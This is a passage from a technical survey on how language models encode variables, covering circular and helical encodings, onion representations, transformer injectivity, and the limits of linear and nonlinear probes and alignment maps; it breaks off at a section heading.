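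In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted this formula, followed by a linear map, to several kinds of network. In small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, the formula explained about 94% of the variance in the activations, and the networks still gave the right answer 99.97% of the time when the formula's output replaced the real activation. For sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", the $R^2$ was above 0.60 in three large language models and above 0.90 in three models built to produce sentence embeddings. Zhang and McCoy chose the roles themselves and used a single sentence template, so these results are only weak evidence of how the models handle freer text.

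Some of the small networks had an additive format without full linear access. Ordinary linear decoders could not recover the numbers at certain positions, even though replacing the activation with the fitted formula's output caused no errors. Additive encodings with overlapping vectors would produce this pattern.

The claim that a network composes roles and fillers can be tested on word–role pairs that were absent from the fitting. A good fit to familiar pairs is not enough, because each pair contributes one fixed vector after the linear map, and a list of unrelated vectors could fit those pairs just as well. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" appeared but was never the subject. The formula still gave good approximations for sentences with "scientist" as the subject,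 which a list of unrelated vectors could not do.

McCoy and colleagues found activations close to the formula in all seven large language models they examined. In one of the models, they studied arithmetic, logic and computer code as well as language. They also edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject to the object. The network then behaved as though the text had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", which is evidence for a use claim as well as a formation claim.

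### Relations between activations

"Linear" can also describe the link between two activations. For a relation such as country and capital, the claim is that one matrix $W$ and one constant $b$ turn the activation for any country at an earlier layer $l$ into the activation for its capital at the last layer $L$:

$$h^{(L)}_{\text{capital}} \approx W h^{(l)}_{\text{country}} + b .$$

This implies nothing about a single direction, since $W$ may use every dimension. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, $W$ has almost 17 million entries, so only pairs that weren't used to fit it count as evidence.

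Merullo and colleagues found that such maps fit relations whose pairs often appear together in the training data and tend to fail for rarer ones. According to Lee and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues had already found in 2024 that a linear map works for countries and capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both relations well. The problem is therefore the format, and the models must retrieve a chief executive's name in some way that this equation doesn't capture.

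Lee and colleagues consider it an open question whether frequency causes the linear format and whether it is the only factor. They also suggest, in what they call a largely speculative explanation, that linear encodings arise because networks tend to use ways of retrieving information that take little computation. Frequent relations may also differ from rare ones in other respects. For instance, a country's capital changes less often than a company's chief executive. Training two models on texts that differ only in how often certain pairs appear together would show whether frequency itself causes the linear format.

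## Format: circles, helices and other curved encodings

A network can encode a variable with one degree of freedom along a curve that spans two, three or nine dimensions of activation space. Similarly, the tip of a clock's hour hand moves in a plane, although the time alone determines its position. A claim about a curved encoding should therefore give both the dimension of the variable and the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains the curve.

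Researchers often use "nonlinear" for two different kinds of encoding. A circle lies in a plane, so a researcher who knows the plane can read both coordinates with weighted sums, or replace them with coordinates from another run, without changing the rest of the activation. Some small networks store several variables along the same directions at different magnitudes, so no fixed subspace contains one variable without the others.

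### The weekday circle

Suppose a layer places day $k$, with Monday as 0 and Sunday as 6, at

$$(x, y) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

Over the seven days, $x$ and $y$ each average zero, have a variance of one half and are uncorrelated. Least squares therefore gives each weight separately, as a covariance divided by a variance, and the best linear decoder of the day number is

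$$\hat k = 3 - x - 2.08\,y .$$

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Decoder's answer | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.80 | 5.25 | 4.00 |

The average squared error is 1.34 and the variance of the day numbers is 4, so $R^2 = 1 - 1.34/4 \approx 0.66$. Most of the error comes from Monday and Sunday, the two ends of the scale. For $n$ equally spaced values, the best $R^2$ is $6/\big((n^2-1)\sin^2(\pi/n)\big)$, which falls to 0.63 for the twelve months and approaches $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.61, as $n$ grows.

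The circle still determines the day exactly, because each day has its own angle. Even a linear decoder can recover the day if it computes a separate score for each one. When the actual day is $k$, the score $x\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7} + y\sin\frac{2\pi j}{7}$ for day $j$ equals $\cos\frac{2\pi(j-k)}{7}$. This is 1 for the right day and at most about 0.62 for any other, so picking the day with the highest score always gives the right answer. We couldn't tell from either the $R^2$ of 0.66 or the accuracy of 100% that the activations form a circle.

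### When a circle is more than two separate features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such circles in language models. To distinguish a truly two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features plotted together, they call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and dog breeds with one direction each would never be active together.

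Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

$$S(f) = \min I(a; b).$$

For a feature in a plane, the mixture index is the largest share of points that lie very close to a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

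For an ideal weekday circle with equally likely days, the mutual information is at least about 1.95 bits at every rotation, and the mixture index is 2/7 because no straight line passes through more than two corners of a heptagon. Four seasons spaced equally around a circle form a square, and after a 45° turn their coordinates are the four combinations of a plus or minus sign on each axis. If the seasons are equally likely, the two signs are independent and the separability index is zero. A ring of points in a plot is therefore not enough to show that a feature is two-dimensional.

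Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping the directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, and in Mistral 7B for days and months. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. Engels and colleagues had already picked out these circles by eye, and they could not interpret most of the other high-scoring groups. They found that the radius of the circles varied with a third coordinate, a kind of intensity, so a cone describes the shape better than a circle does.

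To test use, they gave the models calendar sums such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Weekday problems solved | Month problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the sums, so the formation claim holds for it without a use claim about this task.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to the circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the later layers can work out an answer from the circle alone. It is less clear whether they rely only on the circle in a normal run, because the averaging removed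 any other copy of the day that they might have used.

Two further results support the circular format. Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activation to points across the plane, including well inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended on the angle. They also tested phrases such as "very late on Monday", which the model represented on the side of Monday nearest to Tuesday.

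### Numbers on a helix

Adding a straight line to a circle gives a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three language models place the numbers from 0 to 99 on a generalised helix with several circles and one shared line:

$$h_a = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\big]^{\top}.$$

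The periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix fitted by regression. The numbers 37 and 47 are at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and differ only on the circle with period 100 and along the line. The formula has nine terms, but $\sin(2\pi a/2)$ is zero for every whole number, so the curve for this one-dimensional variable occupies at most eight dimensions.

Circles suit addition because position on a circle wraps around after a full turn, just as the last digit of a number wraps around after 9. On the circle with period 10, a turn of seven tenths followed by one of five tenths ends at two tenths, which matches the last digit of 7 + 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J adds in a similar way. On their account, attention heads move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, and MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a+b$.

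To test the format, they ran a model on a sum with a different first number, $a'+b$, and replaced the activation at $a'$ with the fitted helix point for $a$. They measured how much this raised the score of the answer $a+b$. The table gives the rise at the best layer for GPT-J, as a percentage of the rise from inserting the whole activation for $a$. For comparison, it also gives results for the nine leading principal components of that activation (the directions along which activations vary most), the helix without its line, and a polynomial with nine terms. A figure above 100% means the replacement raised the score more than the whole activation did.

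| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| $a-23$ | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| $a$ odd or even | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

The polynomial has as many terms as the helix, so greater flexibility alone does not explain why the helix does better on addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. But the line adds little to the circles (86% with it, 82% without), so the evidence is stronger for periodic structure than for a helix in particular. On three of the tasks, the principal components do better than the helix, so the activations contain something that the model uses and the formula leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept this and limit their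 firm conclusion to addition.

The range of inputs matters too. In GPT-J, the leading principal component jumps at 100, where numbers gain a third digit, so a helix fitted to numbers up to 99 can't simply be extended to larger ones.

### Encodings that no subspace isolates

Circles and helices break the rule that every feature is one-dimensional, but each variable still has its own subspace. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small recurrent networks in which variables don't each have their own subspace. They trained the networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them, so each network's single running vector had to hold the whole sequence.

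The smallest networks appear to use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurs, and to mark its position by size:

$$h \approx \sum_j s_j\, e(i_j).$$

Here $e(i_j)$ is the vector for the symbol at position $j$, and the scale $s_j$ shrinks with each position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the outer symbol before it can read the next one.

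A toy version stores three letters in one number, $h = i_1 + \frac12 i_2 + \frac14 i_3$, where each $i_k$ is +1 for the letter A and −1 for B. The sequence ABB becomes $1 - 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$. This is positive, so the first letter is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.75, so the second is B, and adding 0.5 leaves −0.25, so the third is also B. The number determines all three letters, but the best linear decoder of the second letter has an $R^2$ of only $0.25/1.3125 \approx 0.19$. All three letters are stored along the same line, so any intervention that replaces the value on that line replaces all of them.

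Csordás and colleagues used three kinds of intervention to try to change chosen symbols in the stored sequence. The table shows how often the network then output exactly the intended sequence.

| Size of the running vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
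| Scaled symbol vectors | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

A search for subspaces could fail because the search method is flawed. To check, Csordás and colleagues ran the search on networks of the same small sizes that did not receive their own previous output as input. It succeeded on those networks, which makes the zeros in the table much more convincing.

The right-hand columns show that changing scaled vectors also works in the largest networks, where each position does have its own subspace. The evidence for an onion is therefore that changing scaled vectors works and changing subspaces fails in the same network, because the first result alone doesn't distinguish an onion from separate subspaces.

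An onion representation is linear in one sense, because replacing one symbol with another at a given position always adds the same vector. It isn't linear in the other two senses, because a linear decoder can't recover the symbols and the symbols don't have separate directions. So "nonlinear" is a poor description of this format unless the writer specifies which sense is meant.

Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn onions too, but they did not test any. An onion suits a network that reads its memory in order, whereas attention can look up each earlier token directly. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, studied three models with seven or eight billion parameters. In late layers, the angles between activations tracked how similar the predictions were, but the activations' lengths mostly did not. This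 is only slight evidence against a code based on size, because an onion could still be encoded in the relative sizes of parts within a single activation.

### Beliefs on a curve

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a variable that never appears in the text. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched that distribution, so it had in effect estimated the mean and the standard deviation. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a smooth, strongly curved line.

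A linear classifier with a separate score for each of the nine means was right 87% of the time at the earliest layer and 99% at the last. But a decoder trained to separate a mean of 300 from one of 350 got worse on pairs further along the curve, because the direction from one value to the next changes along the curve. If the means lay on a straight line, the direction that separates one pair of neighbours would separate every pair.

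They then tried to move the model's estimate from 300 to 500. When they added half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700, the predictions centred on 500 but spread far too widely. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

The straight path did not have to fail. At the last layer, where this experiment took place, the model computes a score for each number by a weighted sum, apart from a rescaling step. If the scores followed the normal distribution exactly, averaging those for means of 300 and 700 would give

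$$-\frac{(n-300)^2 + (n-700)^2}{4\sigma^2} = -\frac{(n-500)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \text{constant},$$

which is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same spread. So the bad result tells us something about how this model stores its estimate, perhaps about its scores for very unlikely numbers. The task by itself does not require a curve.

### Telling the formats apart

A researcher who suspects a curve should first average the activations for each value of the variable, over inputs that vary in everything else, to remove much of the unrelated variation. She should then subtract the overall average and compute the spectrum, the amount of variance along each principal component. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels shows how much variance a component can have from noise alone.

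For the days of the week, three ideal formats give different results:

| | Line | Circle | Seven perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero components | 1 | 2, equal | 6, equal |
| Predicted place of a day left out of the fit | On the line | On the circle | None |
| Days passed on a straight path from Monday to Thursday | Tuesday, Wednesday | Tuesday, Wednesday, with less confidence | None |

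She should look at the shape of the averages as well as the spectrum, since a filled disc and a circle can have the same two components. A plot of the two leading components can also mislead, because it can show a circle even when the seven days have perpendicular directions. If $e_k$ is the direction for day $k$, projecting all seven onto a suitable plane puts $e_k$ at an angle of $2\pi k/7$, which makes a perfect weekday circle. That plane holds only a third of the variance between days, while for a real circle it would hold all of it. A report of a circle should therefore state how much of that variance the plane holds.

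The researcher should fit each candidate formula without some of the values, predict where those values lie, and compare the errors, because a flexible enough curve passes through any set of points. For example, the sum of a constant and three circles has seven terms, so it fits any seven averages exactly. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that leaving out some of the numbers made no meaningful difference to their results. This test is much stronger for a variable with many values, such as the number of characters in a line of text, than for the days of the week. Comparing nonlinear decoders can't replace it, because a decoder with unlimited power can succeed on almost any format.

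Moving an activation from one known value to another gives little evidence about the path between them, so a test of the path has to include points in between. Haim and McNamee added the difference between the average activations for two months at the month's token, and in roughly the first two thirds of the layers this shifted the answer towards the new month. The same shift would occur if the months were encoded as a line, a circle or twelve unrelated directions, because the displacement ends near the new month's average in every case.

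The values should also be far apart. A straight path between two neighbouring days hardly differs from the arc, since its midpoint is at 0.90 of the circle's radius. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is at 0.22. If later layers respond to the angle, the answer along this path still passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, though with smaller differences between the scores. The researcher should therefore record the scores for all the days, because the top answer alone could be the same on the straight path and the arc.

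### Can linear features form a circle?

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a circle can arise from ordinary features with one direction each. If "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, an overlap between their directions helps, because each word is evidence for the other. Earlier work on superposition assumed that features are mostly unrelated, so that any overlap is harmful.

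Researchers trained an autoencoder to compress and rebuild lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Each month was a separate yes-or-no feature. The directions the autoencoder learned for the twelve months still formed a circle in their two leading components, with seasonal words beside the months they occur with. The circle was already in the data, because months that are close in the calendar appear together more often.

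In a smaller experiment with twelve features correlated in a ring, the arrangement of the features depended on how many dimensions the network had. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve, each feature had its own direction perpendicular to all the others. Penalising large weights during training, as developers of language models commonly do, also favours arrangements that exploit correlations.

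This account predicts that the order of words around a circle depends on how often they appear together, and that the circle fades as a layer gets wider. When a text mentions both January and July, their directions should add and largely cancel in the plane of the circle, while other dimensions still show which months occurred. If the circle is instead a single two-dimensional feature, nearly all the information about the month should lie in the plane, intermediate times should fall between the months, and later layers should respond to the angle.

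Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a stricter version of the linear view. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from a large fixed set, and that small groups of feature vectors are linearly independent. If a text can have four or more features active at once and each weekday is a feature, their condition makes all seven weekday vectors independent. The vectors then can't fit in a plane, and any weekday circle is a projection of a higher-dimensional arrangement. Their experiments on two embedding models support the idea of stable features in general, but don't test the geometry of weekdays. About 70% of the features in a sparse autoencoder with some 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger autoencoders.

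The evidence is mixed. GPT-2 has calendar circles but can't do calendar arithmetic, which suggests that the circles came from the statistics of text rather than a need for arithmetic. Engels and colleagues scored two-dimensional projections, so their scores can't rule out a larger set of separate features behind the circle. But their interventions show that the plane alone can support the calculation in Mistral and Llama. Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder did no calculation.

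The two accounts mostly answer different questions. Correlations in text may explain why a circle forms, and the model may then use it as a circle. Prieto and colleagues themselves explain structure that appears without correlations by introducing a separate kind of feature that encodes a value, not just the presence of a word. Researchers could test the origin of the month circle by training models on text in which the months appear together in a different pattern and checking whether the order around the circle changes.

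### The search for a nonlinear variable in a language model

In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model with a nonlinear representation of a causal variable, meaning one that later computation depends on. They did not count the weekday circle, because it lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. The number helix also lies in a linear subspace, so it does not qualify either.

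The 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists several reports of nonlinear encodings, but no clear counterexample. It lists the onion only in recurrent networks. For pretrained language models, it lists circles for dates, spirals for numbers and the periodic table, and a format called centroid affinity for the word "an" in GPT-2 Large. The list shows where researchers reported each format, but doesn't establish that later computation depends on it.

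Sarfati and colleagues' curve is closer to a counterexample, because moving along it changes the output in the intended way. They also report that the activations for different combinations of mean and standard deviation are not the sum of a curve for each, so the activation can't be cleanly divided into one part for the mean and another for the standard deviation. Some subspace might still carry the mean alone, and their steering experiments did not search for one. A convincing counterexample would need an intervention that works without a fixed subspace, a search for subspaces that fails, and a control in which the same search succeeds. Csordás and colleagues had all three for their small networks.

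## How powerful a decoder to allow

Finding a curved or nested encoding requires a decoder that can do more than take weighted sums. But a stronger decoder may compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the activation. With no limit on the decoder, the claim that a layer represents a variable is true for nearly any layer and variable.

### What an unrestricted decoder can find

Later layers can keep or lose information about the input but cannot add any. If $z$ is a property of the input and $h^{(l)}$ is everything in layer $l$, at all token positions together, then

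$$I(z; h^{(1)}) \ge I(z; h^{(2)}) \ge I(z; h^{(3)}) \ge \dots$$

A single position can still gain information from others through attention, but the last layer as a whole contains no more information about the subject of a sentence than the embeddings did. The layers change the form of that information, and therefore how easily later computation can access it.

Now suppose that a layer loses nothing, so that two different inputs $x$ never produce the same activation. Mathematicians call such a function $g$ from inputs to activations injective. A strong enough decoder can then work backwards from the activation to the input and compute any function $f$ of it:

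$$f\big(g^{-1}(h)\big) = f(x).$$

The function could be the subject's number, or whether the text has a prime number of letters. By this standard the network represents both at every layer, even if it is untrained, so naming the variable and the layer rules nothing out. Naming the token position still rules some claims out. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at "keys" doesn't depend on the later word "cabinet", so no decoder can recover "cabinet" from it.

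An encrypted letter is similar. It contains the whole message, and someone with the key can read it, but we wouldn't expect a postman without the key to act on it.

### Whether language models keep the whole input

This matters in practice only if real networks keep most of their input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that they do. They prove that, with probability one, a transformer that reads from left to right gives every possible prompt a different activation at its last token.

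The proof assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It also assumes that the network is built from very smooth (real-analytic) functions, that its initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and that training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

For two different prompts, the squared distance between their final activations is a real-analytic function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing in. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts. For example, if the prompts differ at an early word, an attention head can copy that word to the last position. Random initial weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one, and since there are finitely many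 prompts, they also separate all pairs at once with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues show that if the initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that two prompts share a final activation remains zero after gradient descent.

Two different prompts can produce the same activations, but only if someone builds the model to allow it, for instance by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for such collisions in several trained models, comparing about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' activations was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last, both well above the collision threshold of 0.000001.

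The theorem is about real numbers with unlimited precision, which no computer stores. GPT-2 small's final activation has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each, while specifying an arbitrary sequence of 1,024 tokens from its vocabulary of 50,257 takes about 16,000 bits. Some prompts of that length must therefore share an activation at 16-bit precision. Most of these prompts would be gibberish, but ordinary text needs far fewer bits per token. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models on large sets of prompts, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers.

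*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that language models are invertible only in a restricted sense. Several of their components map different vectors to the same result, so an arbitrary vector may not correspond to any sensible text. Invertibility is guaranteed for activations that real prompts produce, but not for those that a researcher creates by an intervention.

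Recovering a prompt from its activations is also feasible. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that does this one token at a time. It adds candidate tokens to the part of the prompt it has already recovered, runs the model, and keeps the token whose activation matches. In GPT-2 small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the activations at every position, not only the last, and it runs GPT-2 for every check. As a decoder, SipIt therefore contains a complete copy of the network under study plus a search procedure.

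Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the reason is not that the information is missing, and that their result gives probing a sound foundation. The conclusion about failures seems right, but for successes the result is more a reason for caution. If the information is always there, an unrestricted decoder is certain to succeed, and the only open question is what kind of decoder is needed to recover the information.

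### Any network, any algorithm

Changing activations instead of only reading them does not solve this problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that even when a researcher edits the encoding of "plural" and the verb changes, the result can be an artifact of the decoder.

They study interchange interventions, in which a researcher replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another run. To define the "part", the researcher picks an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates, and assigns some of these coordinates to a variable in a hypothesised algorithm. She replaces those coordinates with their values from the other run, applies $\phi^{-1}$ to return to ordinary activations, and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of cases in which the network's output matches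 the algorithm's output after the same swap.

The simplest alignment map leaves the activation unchanged, so each variable must occupy its own set of neurons. A linear map rotates or reflects the space, so each variable occupies a subspace. A nonlinear map may bend the space in any reversible way. Sutter and colleagues trained their linear and nonlinear maps by adjusting $\phi$ to make the outputs after swapping agree with the algorithm as often as possible.

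They prove that, if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
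- The network solves the task.

A two-sentence case shows how the proof works. Let $\phi$ send the activation for "The key to the old cabinet" to the coordinates $(1, 1)$ and the activation for "The keys to the old cabinet" to $(2, 2)$. Either coordinate alone identifies the whole sentence. The researcher declares that the first coordinate holds the subject's number. When she puts the plural sentence's first coordinate into the singular run, she gets $(2, 1)$, a point that no ordinary input produces. She is therefore free to choose where $\phi^{-1}$ sends it, and she picks an unused activation that makes the network output "are". The reverse swap gives $(1, 2)$, which she sends to an unused activation that makes it output "is". Both interventions succeed, although she built the answers into $\phi$. The same construction works for every other algorithm that solves the task. There are always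 enough unused activations, because a layer has uncountably many possible activations for each output and only countably many inputs.

An exact match also holds after any reversible rewriting of the network's variables. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, the match therefore doesn't show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables unless the researcher specifies which block of the network corresponds to which variable.

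### What happened in random networks

The theorem proves only that such a map exists. To see whether training finds one, Sutter and colleagues used the hierarchical equality task, in which a network receives two pairs of vectors and must output true if both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. Their network had three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, the alignment was good in early layers and much worse in the third, which seems to show where the content is located. With nonlinear maps, the alignment was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about location disappeared.

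They then tried networks with random weights. These networks can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last condition. The most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy on a task with only two possible answers.

Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm first determines whether the names are in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks a name accordingly. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size tested.

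The training history of the largest model is more encouraging. The model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map aligned almost perfectly at every step, including those before learning began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training. The linear map's alignment improved roughly as the model's performance did, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. So the map needed for alignment became simpler as the model learned, a change in the network that the eight-layer map could not detect.

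Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear map is the one to trust, but say they can't justify it formally. They point out that the linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did, so it too may have "learned the task".

The maps that Sutter and colleagues learned generalised to held-out data, even though the map in the proof is a giant lookup table, which would suggest overfitting. They list this generalisation as something they can't yet explain. When the test sentences used names that never appeared in the training sentences, no map worked for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map reasonably good. The random model's map therefore seems to have depended on particular names, and testing on new sentences alone had not distinguished the two models.

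The maps also failed on some algorithms. One candidate for the equality task copies the first vector and leaves the rest of the computation for later. Every map stayed near 50% accuracy on it, even though the theorem guarantees that a perfect one exists. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, a nonlinear map exceeded 99% on those examples, so it could memorise a few cases but lacked the capacity for the full construction. In practice, then, a nonlinear map's limits depend on its size and training, and nobody chose them for a reason connected with the network.

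### Why linear decoders don't settle it

Researchers usually allow only linear decoders. The rationale, which Geiger and colleagues give and neuroscientists share, is that if a weighted sum can recover some information, a later part of the system can probably read it out easily. Geiger and colleagues also report that some neuroscientists find arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others find them needlessly restrictive.

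Both complaints are fair. Requiring a linear decoder wrongly excludes encodings that a network can use, such as the one from which a ReLU recovers two rare features in Shi and colleagues' one-number network.

A linear decoder can also be too powerful, because a layer can make a function of its inputs linearly decodable by accident. With two inputs of +1 or −1, a few dozen ReLU units with random weights and biases almost always let a linear decoder recover any function of the inputs, including their product. High linear decoding accuracy in a wide layer may therefore have little to do with training.

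Linear alignment maps have a similar weakness. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them find features that imitate the hypothesised variable by linking causally unrelated properties. In one test case, a map made the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number. Maps that combined a rotation with a more general linear step raised this risk, while plain rotations missed meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more expressive map. Researchers who use only linear maps therefore still have to trade one risk against the other.

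### Penalising the decoder for its own work

Researchers can allow strong decoders if they measure how well those decoders could do without using anything the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, every word type gets a fixed random label, so "keys" might always be a 1 and "doors" always a 0. No network has learned these labels, so a decoder can get them right only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. A decoder that scores 95% on real labels and 65% on random ones gives better evidence than one that scores 97% and 92%, despite being less accurate on the real labels.

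Selectivity penalises a decoder for memorising labels but not for computing the variable itself. Suppose a decoder extracts the last letter of the subject and applies the rule "ends in s, therefore plural". It does well on real labels and badly on random ones, which follow no simple rule, so its selectivity is high even though the decoder, rather than the network, applies the rule. Conversely, a decoder large enough to read a complicated encoding may also be large enough to memorise the vocabulary. It then scores 99% on both real and random labels, with a selectivity of zero, whether or not the network encodes the variable.

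*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Without a decoder, sending the labels of 10,000 phrases, half singular and half plural, takes 10,000 bits. In one version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides fit the same decoder to the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. If the decoder predicts the labels almost perfectly after 500 phrases, the total is not much more than 500 bits, but if it needs 6,000 phrases, the total is nearer to 6,000 bits. The decoders in the two cases may end up equally accurate, but the shorter description shows that the variable was easier to find.

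The method measures how easily a new decoder learns to read the variable. The network's later layers are already trained, so they may easily read an encoding that a new decoder needs 6,000 examples to learn, and description length would undervalue that encoding. It would also give a good score to a variable that is easy to learn but that nothing in the network uses.

### Usable information

The inequality at the start of this section makes all layers look alike because it assumes a perfect decoder. Usable information drops that assumption. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of decoders, and let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(z)$ be the lowest average loss, in bits, that any of them can reach without seeing the activation, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid h)$ the lowest with it. Then

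$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid h).$$

Unlike ordinary information, usable information can grow from one layer to the next. In the toy network with inputs $a$ and $b$, a linear decoder gets no usable information about the product from layer 1 and the full bit from layer 2. So it makes sense again to specify the layer in a claim, and processing can make information more usable.

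Usable information depends on $\mathcal{V}$, but its definition doesn't specify how to choose $\mathcal{V}$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, usable information is the same as ordinary information, and the original problem returns. Restricting $\mathcal{V}$ to linear functions leads to the same mistakes as using a linear decoder.

One principled choice is to give the decoder the same form as the component that reads the activation next. Pimentel and colleagues proposed this in 2022 in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. For an attention head in GPT-2 small, the decoder would be a linear map from 768 numbers to 64, followed by the comparison of queries and keys. For an MLP, it would have one hidden layer as wide as the MLP's. This fits Mallory's view that format includes only what affects the operations that use a vehicle.

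A decoder of the right form still has its own weights, so it shows what some component of that kind could extract. The component actually in the network may have learned to ignore that information. A researcher who tests only the next component could also wrongly conclude that information is inaccessible, because the residual stream carries information past that component, and several later layers may recover together what none of them could recover alone.

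### Comparing with an untrained network

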